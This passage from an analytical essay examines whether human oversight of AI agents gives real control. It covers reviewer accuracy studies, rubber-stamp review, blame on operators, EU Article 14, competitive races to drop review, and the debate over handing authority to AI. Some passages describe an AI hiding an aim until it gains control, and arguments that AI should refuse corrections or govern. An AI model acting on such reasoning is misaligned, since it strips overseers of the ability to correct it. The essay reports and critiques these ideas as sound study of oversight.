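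They also tried nine kinds of AI help for the raters. Search results with relevant quotations worked best. This evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and left it about the same on sentences the AI had judged wrongly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than unaided raters. With evidence alone and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, making 29% fewer errors than the AI alone.

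Some of that gain may reflect practice, because the final group included people from earlier rounds. In a later round, more experienced raters no longer benefited from the evidence, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The raters were also slow, taking about four minutes per sentence, and several people judged each one.

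Newer results across more tasks show smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgments added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added at most 8.9 points.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks. They also found considerable room for improvement, but combining judgments produced little gain on average. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

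An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose an AI judges 90 of 100 refunds correctly. A supervisor working alone correctly judges 70 of the 90 that the AI gets right and 5 of the 10 that it gets wrong, for a total of 75. With the AI's help, she correctly judges 87 of the 90 but only 2 of the 10, for a total of 89. A company that tracked only her accuracy would conclude that the assistance had worked, even though she now corrects 2 of the AI's errors instead of 5.

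### Dividing the work

For the refund team, these results favour having the automated check examine every payment and reserving people for cases where they have information the check lacks. Questions about what an instruction meant should go to the manager who gave it. If the check gives different verdicts when run repeatedly on the same payment, the case can go to a supervisor, who should see the order and the policy but not the verdicts. A supervisor's refusal should be enough to stop a payment, but releasing one that the check has blocked should take more than one click, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that the classifier blocked.

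A few decisions, such as changing the system that stores customers' bank details, justify a full human review as well as the automated check. In these cases too, the reviewer should decide before she sees the check's result.

People should also write the criteria and revise them when the check fails. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and AI took turns improving code. Letting an AI instead of a person choose among the results did no measurable harm as long as a person still wrote the instructions, although AI raters inflated scores and preferred their own work. The experiment tested coding rather than refund policies, but it suggests that people contributed more by directing the work than by choosing among its results.

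The retailer can test whether it has divided the work well between its supervisors and the automated check by giving both the same planted faults and counting how many each catches that the other misses. It should do this separately for each kind of decision. If supervisors catch almost nothing extra on routine refunds but a good deal on unusual complaints, it can move their hours to the complaints.

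## When does a human in the loop give only the appearance of control?

Assigning people the work where they can add something takes some effort. The retailer could instead put a supervisor's name on every refund to reassure customers and regulators, and never check whether she changes any outcome. Her oversight would then be nominal, which can be worse than having no supervisor because it can lead the company to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

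### Reassurance that adds risk

Suppose the agents pay 200 wrong refunds a day. With no reviewer, the retailer caps refunds at $50, the average wrong refund is $30, and the retailer loses $6,000 a day. Then it hires a supervisor to approve every refund and, feeling safer, raises the cap to $500. The average wrong refund rises to $150. If the supervisor catches 14% of the wrong refunds, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the retailer loses $25,800 a day. She would have to catch 80% to bring the loss back to $6,000.

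*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a similar effect in the public sector. Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. People with real discretion often use it badly. For example, US judges frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the seven policies that call for "meaningful" involvement defines the term.

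The evidence on human reviewers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors, and Yan's participants blocked 60% of an assistant's overreach. This variation is a good reason to test reviewers before relying on them.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on human judgment without such a test. It let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the scores are useful only if they change some sentences, and those changes bring in the errors and biases that worried the court. If the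 court wouldn't have allowed COMPAS without a judge's oversight, it needed evidence that the oversight worked.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight is effective, and win public approval. Green's criticism concerns human oversight of individual decisions. The remedy is closer to value correction, because people would decide in advance what the system is for and whether it should exist.

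Companies have a similar incentive to exaggerate a reviewer's role. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that makes an AI system look better by mentioning a human without explaining what the person achieves. They note that some protections in EU data law cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding a person can remove those protections. Britain's data regulator has said that rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement, but outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from a real review.

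The phrase "in the loop" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Someone kept in the loop by colleagues receives information and usually doesn't need to act, while someone in a control loop makes decisions that change what the machine does. A supervisor who gets a daily summary of refunds is only informed, but a customer who reads that there is a "human in the loop" may assume the supervisor can stop a payment. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. They don't measure how common humanwashing is.

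### Who takes the blame

A nominal role can also leave someone responsible for a failure they had little chance of preventing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They had four minutes and twenty seconds to recover before the plane hit the water. The pilots made serious mistakes, and American headlines focused on those mistakes. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing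 them on other planes.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been watching a video, so she was not blameless. But Elish objects that the attention to the driver's mistake obscured the decisions of people who had more control over the car.

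Green describes a similar response in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known. Elish's comparison suggests that operators are most exposed to blame when they can see and do some things, but not enough to prevent the harm. An approve button puts a refund supervisor in this position, because it records that she approved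 a payment but not how little she knew about it.

Misplaced blame is unfair to the supervisor and makes the next failure more likely. If a retailer dismisses her but leaves the agents' instructions unchanged, her replacement will face the same problem.

### Does adding a person make responsibility clearer?

Zou and colleagues count clearer accountability among the benefits of mixed systems. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some mixed systems nobody can divide responsibility fairly among the individuals involved. They study what they call a human-agent collective, which consists of people, AI agents, their shared environment, a map of who influences whom, and a causal model of how their actions produce outcomes. They score each AI agent from 0 to 1 on four kinds of autonomy:

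- *Epistemic autonomy* is how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's.
- *Executive autonomy* is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve.
- *Evaluative autonomy* is how far its goals differ from its supervisor's.
- *Social autonomy* is roughly the share of its communications that it starts itself.

Their collective autonomy index is

Λ = (1/*k*) × Σ *A*ᵢ*η*ᵢ,

where *k* is the number of AI agents, *A*ᵢ is a weighted average of agent *i*'s four scores, and *η*ᵢ is the number of participants it directly influences, divided by the highest such number in the group. The index summarises the collective, but the theorem depends on a different quantity, *L*. To find *L*, multiply each agent's executive autonomy by its epistemic autonomy, and take the lowest result among the agents that share a feedback cycle with a person.

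Tibebu and Shemtaga set four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome. Only participants who helped cause it may bear any. Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee it. At least one share must be more than trivial, and the shares must add up to 100%. The theorem states that if the smallest feedback cycle containing both people and AI agents has *n* members, no division can meet all four requirements once

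*L* > 1 − 1/*n*.

This threshold is the accountability horizon. The argument is that only the members of the cycle can be responsible for outcomes that depend only on them. Each member can foresee such an outcome with a probability of at most 1 − *L*, because the agents' reasoning is partly hidden from everyone else. Their shares of responsibility therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). For a supervisor and two agents, this total falls below 1 when *L* exceeds the threshold of about 0.67. If *L* is 0.7, each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 10% unassigned.

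The result doesn't apply to one-way chains. If the agents propose refunds, the supervisor decides, and no feedback reaches the agents, Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility can be divided no matter how autonomous the agents are. In a cycle, the agents adjust their proposals to her refusals, and she then responds to the new proposals. This is a difficulty for supporters of mixed systems, because her refusals could also correct the agents through that feedback. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing agents from adapting to reviewers within the same round of decisions. The retailer could collect the refusals and have its policy team revise the agents' instructions on Fridays, which would also leave a record of who changed what.

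The proof assumes that each agent's behaviour is a blend of what its supervisor would want and a policy of its own, that feedback settles into one stable pattern, and that participants can foresee an outcome only if they affect it. The result depends mainly on the assumption about foresight, which is hard to accept. A drunk driver may have only a 1% chance of hitting someone on a given trip, but if he does, few people would call him only 1% responsible.

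The limit of 1 − *L* is also wrong for common outcomes. If the agents overpay nine late returns in ten, the supervisor can predict an overpayment with 90% confidence from past records, even if she has no idea how the agents reason. With *L* at 0.7, the theorem would limit her foresight to 30%. Tibebu and Shemtaga found that 3,000 simulated collectives behaved as the theorem predicts, but the simulations used the same formulas, so they don't test this step.

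Even below the threshold, software may have to bear some of the responsibility. If *L* is 0.5 in the group of three, the supervisor can bear at most half, and the two agents would have to bear the rest, though neither can compensate a customer. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to the group as a whole. For example, a retailer can owe a customer a refund regardless of which employee or agent made the mistake.

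The theorem is therefore weak evidence that accountability is impossible, but the model describes one common shortcut well. A company can always make the shares add up to 100% by naming a single overseer. If she couldn't affect or foresee the outcome, naming her breaks the requirements about cause and foresight, and she becomes a moral crumple zone.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in areas such as education and the administration of justice. An ordinary refund agent would probably not qualify as high-risk. The requirement doesn't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk systems in the Act's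 listed areas of use, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are regulated products or safety components of them.

Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
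- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These abilities mostly help the overseer review the system's actions, and none lets the overseer change its goals. DLA Piper, another law firm, proposes filling that gap much as Cheng and Cheng do, by having companies record overrides and use patterns of disagreement to update their models and rules.

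Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that Article 14 will work well for agents. An emergency switch that responds to set triggers works only if its designers foresaw the danger, and agents often act in situations that nobody anticipated. A manual stop button needs no preset trigger, but a person has to notice the problem before pressing it, which is difficult when many agents act faster than she can follow.

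A person can reverse an agent's actions only if there is a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions leave none. Stopping agents partway through a task can also cause harm. If they halt after marking an order as refunded but before sending the money, the customer gets nothing and the records show no problem.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. Under the Act, the provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign competent people with training and authority, monitor the system and suspend it when serious risks appear. But the paper finds no clear duty to put the provider's more complex measures into practice. Providers may also know too little about the underlying model, because the Act doesn't require the model's developer to disclose enough.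 A company could therefore comply with much of the Act and still have an overseer who can do very little.

### A checklist for real control

A person has real control over a system if she has the information, time and competence to recognise a problem, the authority to stop the system, and the power to change its goals. Suppose the retailer requires a supervisor to approve every refund over $200. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, new instructions cause the agents to treat damaged parcels as lost, so they offer full refunds to customers who should get only partial ones.

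| Condition | Question | The refund supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can she see the evidence she needs? | She sees the amount and the agent's one-line reason, but not the courier's report |
| Time | Can she examine it before the action takes effect? | She has 40 seconds per refund, and checking a courier's report takes three minutes |
| Competence | Would she recognise the fault if she looked? | Yes, because she handled claims herself for eight years |
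| Authority to stop | Can she halt the agents without asking anyone? | She can refuse one refund, but only the IT manager can pause the agents, and he has gone home |
| Power to change goals | Can she correct the instructions, or make someone else do it? | She can email the policy team, which will read her message on Monday |

She meets only one of the five conditions, yet she is named as the approver of every wrong refund. Green notes that some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. But a supervisor under pressure to look independent could refuse a few valid refunds every hour and still miss the fault.

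The retailer could put the courier's report on her screen, send her fewer cases and give her a button that holds all unsent payments. She could then stop most of the wrong refunds that evening, but the agents would start proposing them again as soon as she released the hold. To prevent that, she needs either permission to restore the agents' previous instructions or a colleague on call who has it. One person doesn't need all of these powers, as long as whoever sees the problem can quickly reach someone who can fix its cause.

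The retailer could test the arrangement with an unannounced drill. One Friday evening, it could run a copy of the system with faulty instructions and time how long the staff take to pause the agents and then to correct the instructions. If nobody does either before the payments would have gone out, the retailer should set its refund limit as if it had no supervisor.

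## Will competition push people out, and should they ever step aside?

A retailer whose supervisors pass such a drill may still dismiss them if a rival without supervisors charges less. Other jobs face the same pressure. People who work in companies and governments influence what those institutions aim for, often without a formal oversight role. If agents replace enough of them, an institution could stop serving people even if every agent followed its instructions perfectly.

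### Institutions that have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have broadly served people because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work and thought. That dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. A government that taxes wages, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, but it would have less reason if it relied on taxes from AI profits instead.

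The same dependence exists inside a company. If the retailer's managers ran short of cash and ordered forty clerks to refuse valid refunds, some clerks would object, a few might resign, and one might call the consumer regulator. Fifty agents could carry out the same order within hours, and an automated check wouldn't stop them if the managers also wrote its rules. The clerks' resistance is a way of correcting the company's values rather than the agents'.

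Developers can train agents to refuse unlawful orders, and such agents might refuse more reliably than clerks who fear for their jobs. But the developer would then decide what counts as unlawful, and a single training error would affect all fifty agents, while forty clerks are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Some jobs probably matter more than others for this kind of correction. Automating data entry removes little contact between people, but if agents replace the only employees who talk to customers, managers may stop hearing how their policy affects people.

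Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of influence to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on changing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. No AI has to disobey anyone for this to happen, so aligning each system with its designers' intentions wouldn't prevent it. The researchers think the process could end with people unable to secure the resources they need to live, and possibly with human extinction.

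Historically, the link between needing people and serving them has been loose. Slave economies depended on workers they treated brutally, and many countries look after retired people. Oil money has helped some rulers ignore their citizens, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions may therefore preserve people's influence even when the economy depends less on their work. Norway is only partly reassuring, though, because it still needs its workers.

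*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. That is a strong assumption, because people who lose their jobs can vote for restrictions on AI long before they lose all their power.

### Companies that run without people

Competition could cause this replacement even if most managers disliked it. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023) describes how this might happen after developers have largely solved alignment. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI to eventually outperform people at basically all jobs. Companies run by AI could then operate much faster than those run by people, and would be easier to manage because AI doesn't need the same pay or motivation. He thought the same might apply to armies and governments.

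His remedy was a "leash", a limit that the AI enforces on itself. The AI would have to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just click "OK", so the AI might need to teach her the background and even quiz her.

This would make approval much more informed than the usual button, but also much slower. If each explanation and quiz took 15 minutes, one person could approve only four actions an hour, so a company could use the leash for very few decisions. Passing the quiz would also show only that the person understood the explanation, which may be wrong or misleading.

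Schulman himself called the idea deeply flawed. He expected heavy pressure to remove the leash because it slows things down. He was more worried that regulators would use it to protect jobs, as he said had happened with New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. A rule meant to keep people in control could then block many of AI's benefits. But for a company acting alone, the pressure to remove the leash is the harder problem, because the leash slows the company down but not its rivals.

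### A race between two companies

A simple game shows when that pressure leads companies to drop human review. Two retailers, A and B, use AI agents to handle refunds. Without human review, each company's agents would do $100,000 of harm a month. Review costs each company $20,000 a month and, to begin with, prevents all of that harm.

If a company drops review, it bears 10% of the resulting harm. Its rival bears 20%, because fraudsters learn tricks that work on both companies and customers lose trust in online shops generally. Customers and the public bear the other 70%. If only one company drops review, it can also cut its prices and take $15,000 a month in profit from its rival.

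The table shows how each combination changes the two companies' monthly profits, in thousands of dollars, with A's result first:

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | −20, −20 | −55, +5 |
| **A drops review** | +5, −55 | −30, −30 |

A is $25,000 better off without review whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop it and lose $30,000 each, although they would have lost only $20,000 each if both had kept it. Customers and the public lose another $140,000.

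More generally, let *c* be the cost of review, *g* the profit taken from a rival that keeps it, and *h* the harm that review prevents. If a company bears a share *a* of the harm it causes and its rival bears a share *b*, each company drops review when

*ah* < *c* + *g*,

and both would prefer that neither did when

*c* < (*a* + *b*)*h*.

The companies are trapped when both conditions hold. Here, 10 is less than 35, and 20 is less than 30.

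The trap disappears if reviewers are less effective. With a 60% catch rate, like that of Yan's participants who approved every step, review would prevent $60,000 of harm per company. The two retailers together would bear only $18,000 of that harm, less than the $20,000 cost of review, so they would both agree to drop review. The public would bear the other $42,000 per company. With the 14% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, review would prevent only $14,000 of harm, less than it costs. Competition would then remove a safeguard that was not worth its price, at least if review did nothing to help people correct the agents' aims.

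### Liability and common rules

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can end the race by making each company bear more of the harm it causes. In the example, a company keeps review if it expects to bear more than $35,000 of the $100,000. It already bears $10,000, so customers would have to recover about 28% of the remaining $90,000. That may be difficult if they don't know that an agent wrongly refused their claims, or won't sue over $40.

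Liability also works badly for rare disasters. A company worth $5 million might have a one-in-1,000 chance each month of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a month, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $5,000 a month.

A common rule could require both companies to keep review. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance each month of catching a company without it, a fine above $100,000 outweighs, on average, the $25,000 gain from dropping it. The inspectors have to check that reviewers catch faults, or companies will comply by hiring someone to click "approve". The rule also has to cover every serious competitor, because a foreign retailer outside it could undercut both companies.

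A promise between the companies changes nothing by itself, since each would still gain by breaking it. But they compete every month, and B can threaten to drop review if A does. A would gain $25,000 in the first month of cheating and then be $10,000 worse off each month after that, so by the third month of retaliation it would have lost more than it gained. The threat is weaker if B takes a long time to notice, and useless if A's early lead puts B out of business.

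AI developers face a similar problem in deciding how fast to build more capable systems. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan in which one company pauses its capability research and resumes if the others don't follow. He doubts that agreeing on conditional pauses in advance would be easier, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals were responding.

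The leading AI developers came close to a common position in September 2026. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them to slow the growth of AI capability and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed publicly. President Trump rejected the idea, saying it would hand China an advantage. The evaluators could make cheating easier to notice, but they would do nothing about a competitor that hadn't joined the agreement.

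Governments may also act too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) notes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, long enough for AI to change enormously. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI, requiring human oversight of key decisions and speeding up democratic processes, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

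### How fast could people lose their place?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI affects society. For example, AI may speed up the search for drugs, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find ways to shorten them.

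They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Running a company is similarly open-ended, because a manager often can't tell for years whether a decision was right.

This is good evidence against a sudden replacement of existing companies. It applies less to the companies Schulman described, because a company founded without employees has no habits to change. Such a company would still need customers, suppliers, a bank account and legal permission to operate, all of which other people's institutions control.

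The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a similar argument about timing. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that people who once predicted human displacement would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. But he conceded that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competition, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go.

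Slow change gives people time to adopt rules, but it doesn't alter which choice gives a competitive advantage. Kapoor and colleagues value existing institutions as a source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform. The most important reforms for keeping AI correctable are probably those that let people change rules quickly when they discover a problem.

### The case for stepping aside

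These arguments all treat the loss of human control as bad. Some people think it could be an improvement, and they can point to plenty of evidence in human history. Officials take bribes, supervisors fall asleep, and governments have organised famines and massacres. Human oversight is supposed to protect judges' discretion, but in Green's account some judges used that discretion to override software more harshly for Black defendants.

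Human control may also become more dangerous as agents become more obedient. A dictator who relies on soldiers and clerks has to worry that they will refuse orders, but one with perfectly corrigible agents doesn't. Off-switches and editable instructions protect the public only if the people who control them are accountable to the public. An AI that could refuse orders from an unaccountable person might protect people's values better than an AI that accepted every correction.

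Supporters of handing over decisions also point to self-driving cars. Once evidence shows that they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), some people extend this reasoning. They argue that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical, because people will die who could have been saved.

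In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Others compare humanity to the European aristocracy, which lost relative power during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats continued to live well, and other people gained a say in their own lives.

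The aristocracy's loss of power is a weak precedent for people stepping aside for AI, because aristocrats lost power to other humans, who shared their basic needs and let them vote and own property. If AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight, that might be a reason to give them some influence, but it doesn't follow that they should have final authority over people.

### Proof and the power to reverse

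Alexander would require people to first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned, but Teslo doubts that they could ever determine this. Passing tests wouldn't be enough. If an AI made no serious error in 1,000 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Even that figure assumes that the tests resemble the real job, and testing an AI with control of society would mean actually giving it that control. An AI with a hidden aim would also have a reason to behave well until it had control. The auditing exercise described earlier suggests that outsiders would struggle to find such an aim without the AI's training data.

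Self-driving cars are easier to judge than AI government because researchers can count crashes per mile, compare the rate with that of human drivers and take a faulty model off the road. People don't agree on a similar measure of good government, and they may get only one attempt at handing it over to AI.

A handover of power to AI could be worth much more if people could reverse it. Suppose AI rule would make life better by 1 unit a year for 50 years if the AI were aligned, and worse by 10 units a year if it weren't. With a 10% chance of misalignment, a permanent handover would be worth 50 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10) = −5. If people could recognise a misaligned AI and remove it after one year, the handover would be worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44. With a 5% chance of misalignment, the permanent handover would be worth 22.5 and the reversible one 47.

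The benefit depends on people noticing the problem and on the AI accepting removal. People would also need the skill to govern again, which they might lose after years without practice. They could also remove an AI that was governing well, although they could later reinstate it.

Human control can also lead to irreversible harm. A dictator with obedient AI agents might be impossible to remove, and deaths that better AI decisions would have prevented are permanent. These are strong reasons to limit what any one person can do with AI and to let AI take over tasks where evidence shows that it does better, but weaker reasons to give up the power to take those tasks back.

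Even proof that an AI system has good values would not settle who may authorise a handover to it. Teslo asks where most of humanity gets to consent. A few thousand people at AI companies could judge a system's values correctly and still have no right to make that choice for everyone else.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders argued about these questions in public in November 2026. Mills's report, which Axios published on November 25, relied partly on unnamed sources, who said that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted a February interview in which Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

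Rival executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Ball told Axios that it is extraordinarily common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro's (2026) Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Axios stood by its story.

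Amodei mainly objected that the story confused governing society with completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used about a gradual handover. Amodei's view was "mixed" on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thought more autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases, but wanted limits on how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI. He also thought companies might need to slow or stop some deployments to give workers time to adapt.

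He then accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him about the slogans.

Some critics didn't accept Amodei's reply. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. The reply doesn't address this objection, because it deals with who should govern once powerful AI exists.

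The executives' stated positions on governance itself are close, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks none of them has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. The only alternative he considers no worse than a handover is not building such systems. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Even that would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. As in the race between the retailers, a company that believes in human control may still expect to lose if it slows down first.

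Amodei's distinction is also hard to apply when many completed tasks add up to a policy. Suppose a city council uses agents to decide applications for public housing under rules the councillors wrote. The agents are completing tasks. But if the rules give priority to "urgent need" without defining it, the agents will define it through thousands of decisions, so they will set housing policy although nobody gave them that authority. The councillors can regain control of the policy by examining the pattern of decisions and writing a definition, but only while they still understand the decisions well enough to see what the agents have been treating as urgent.
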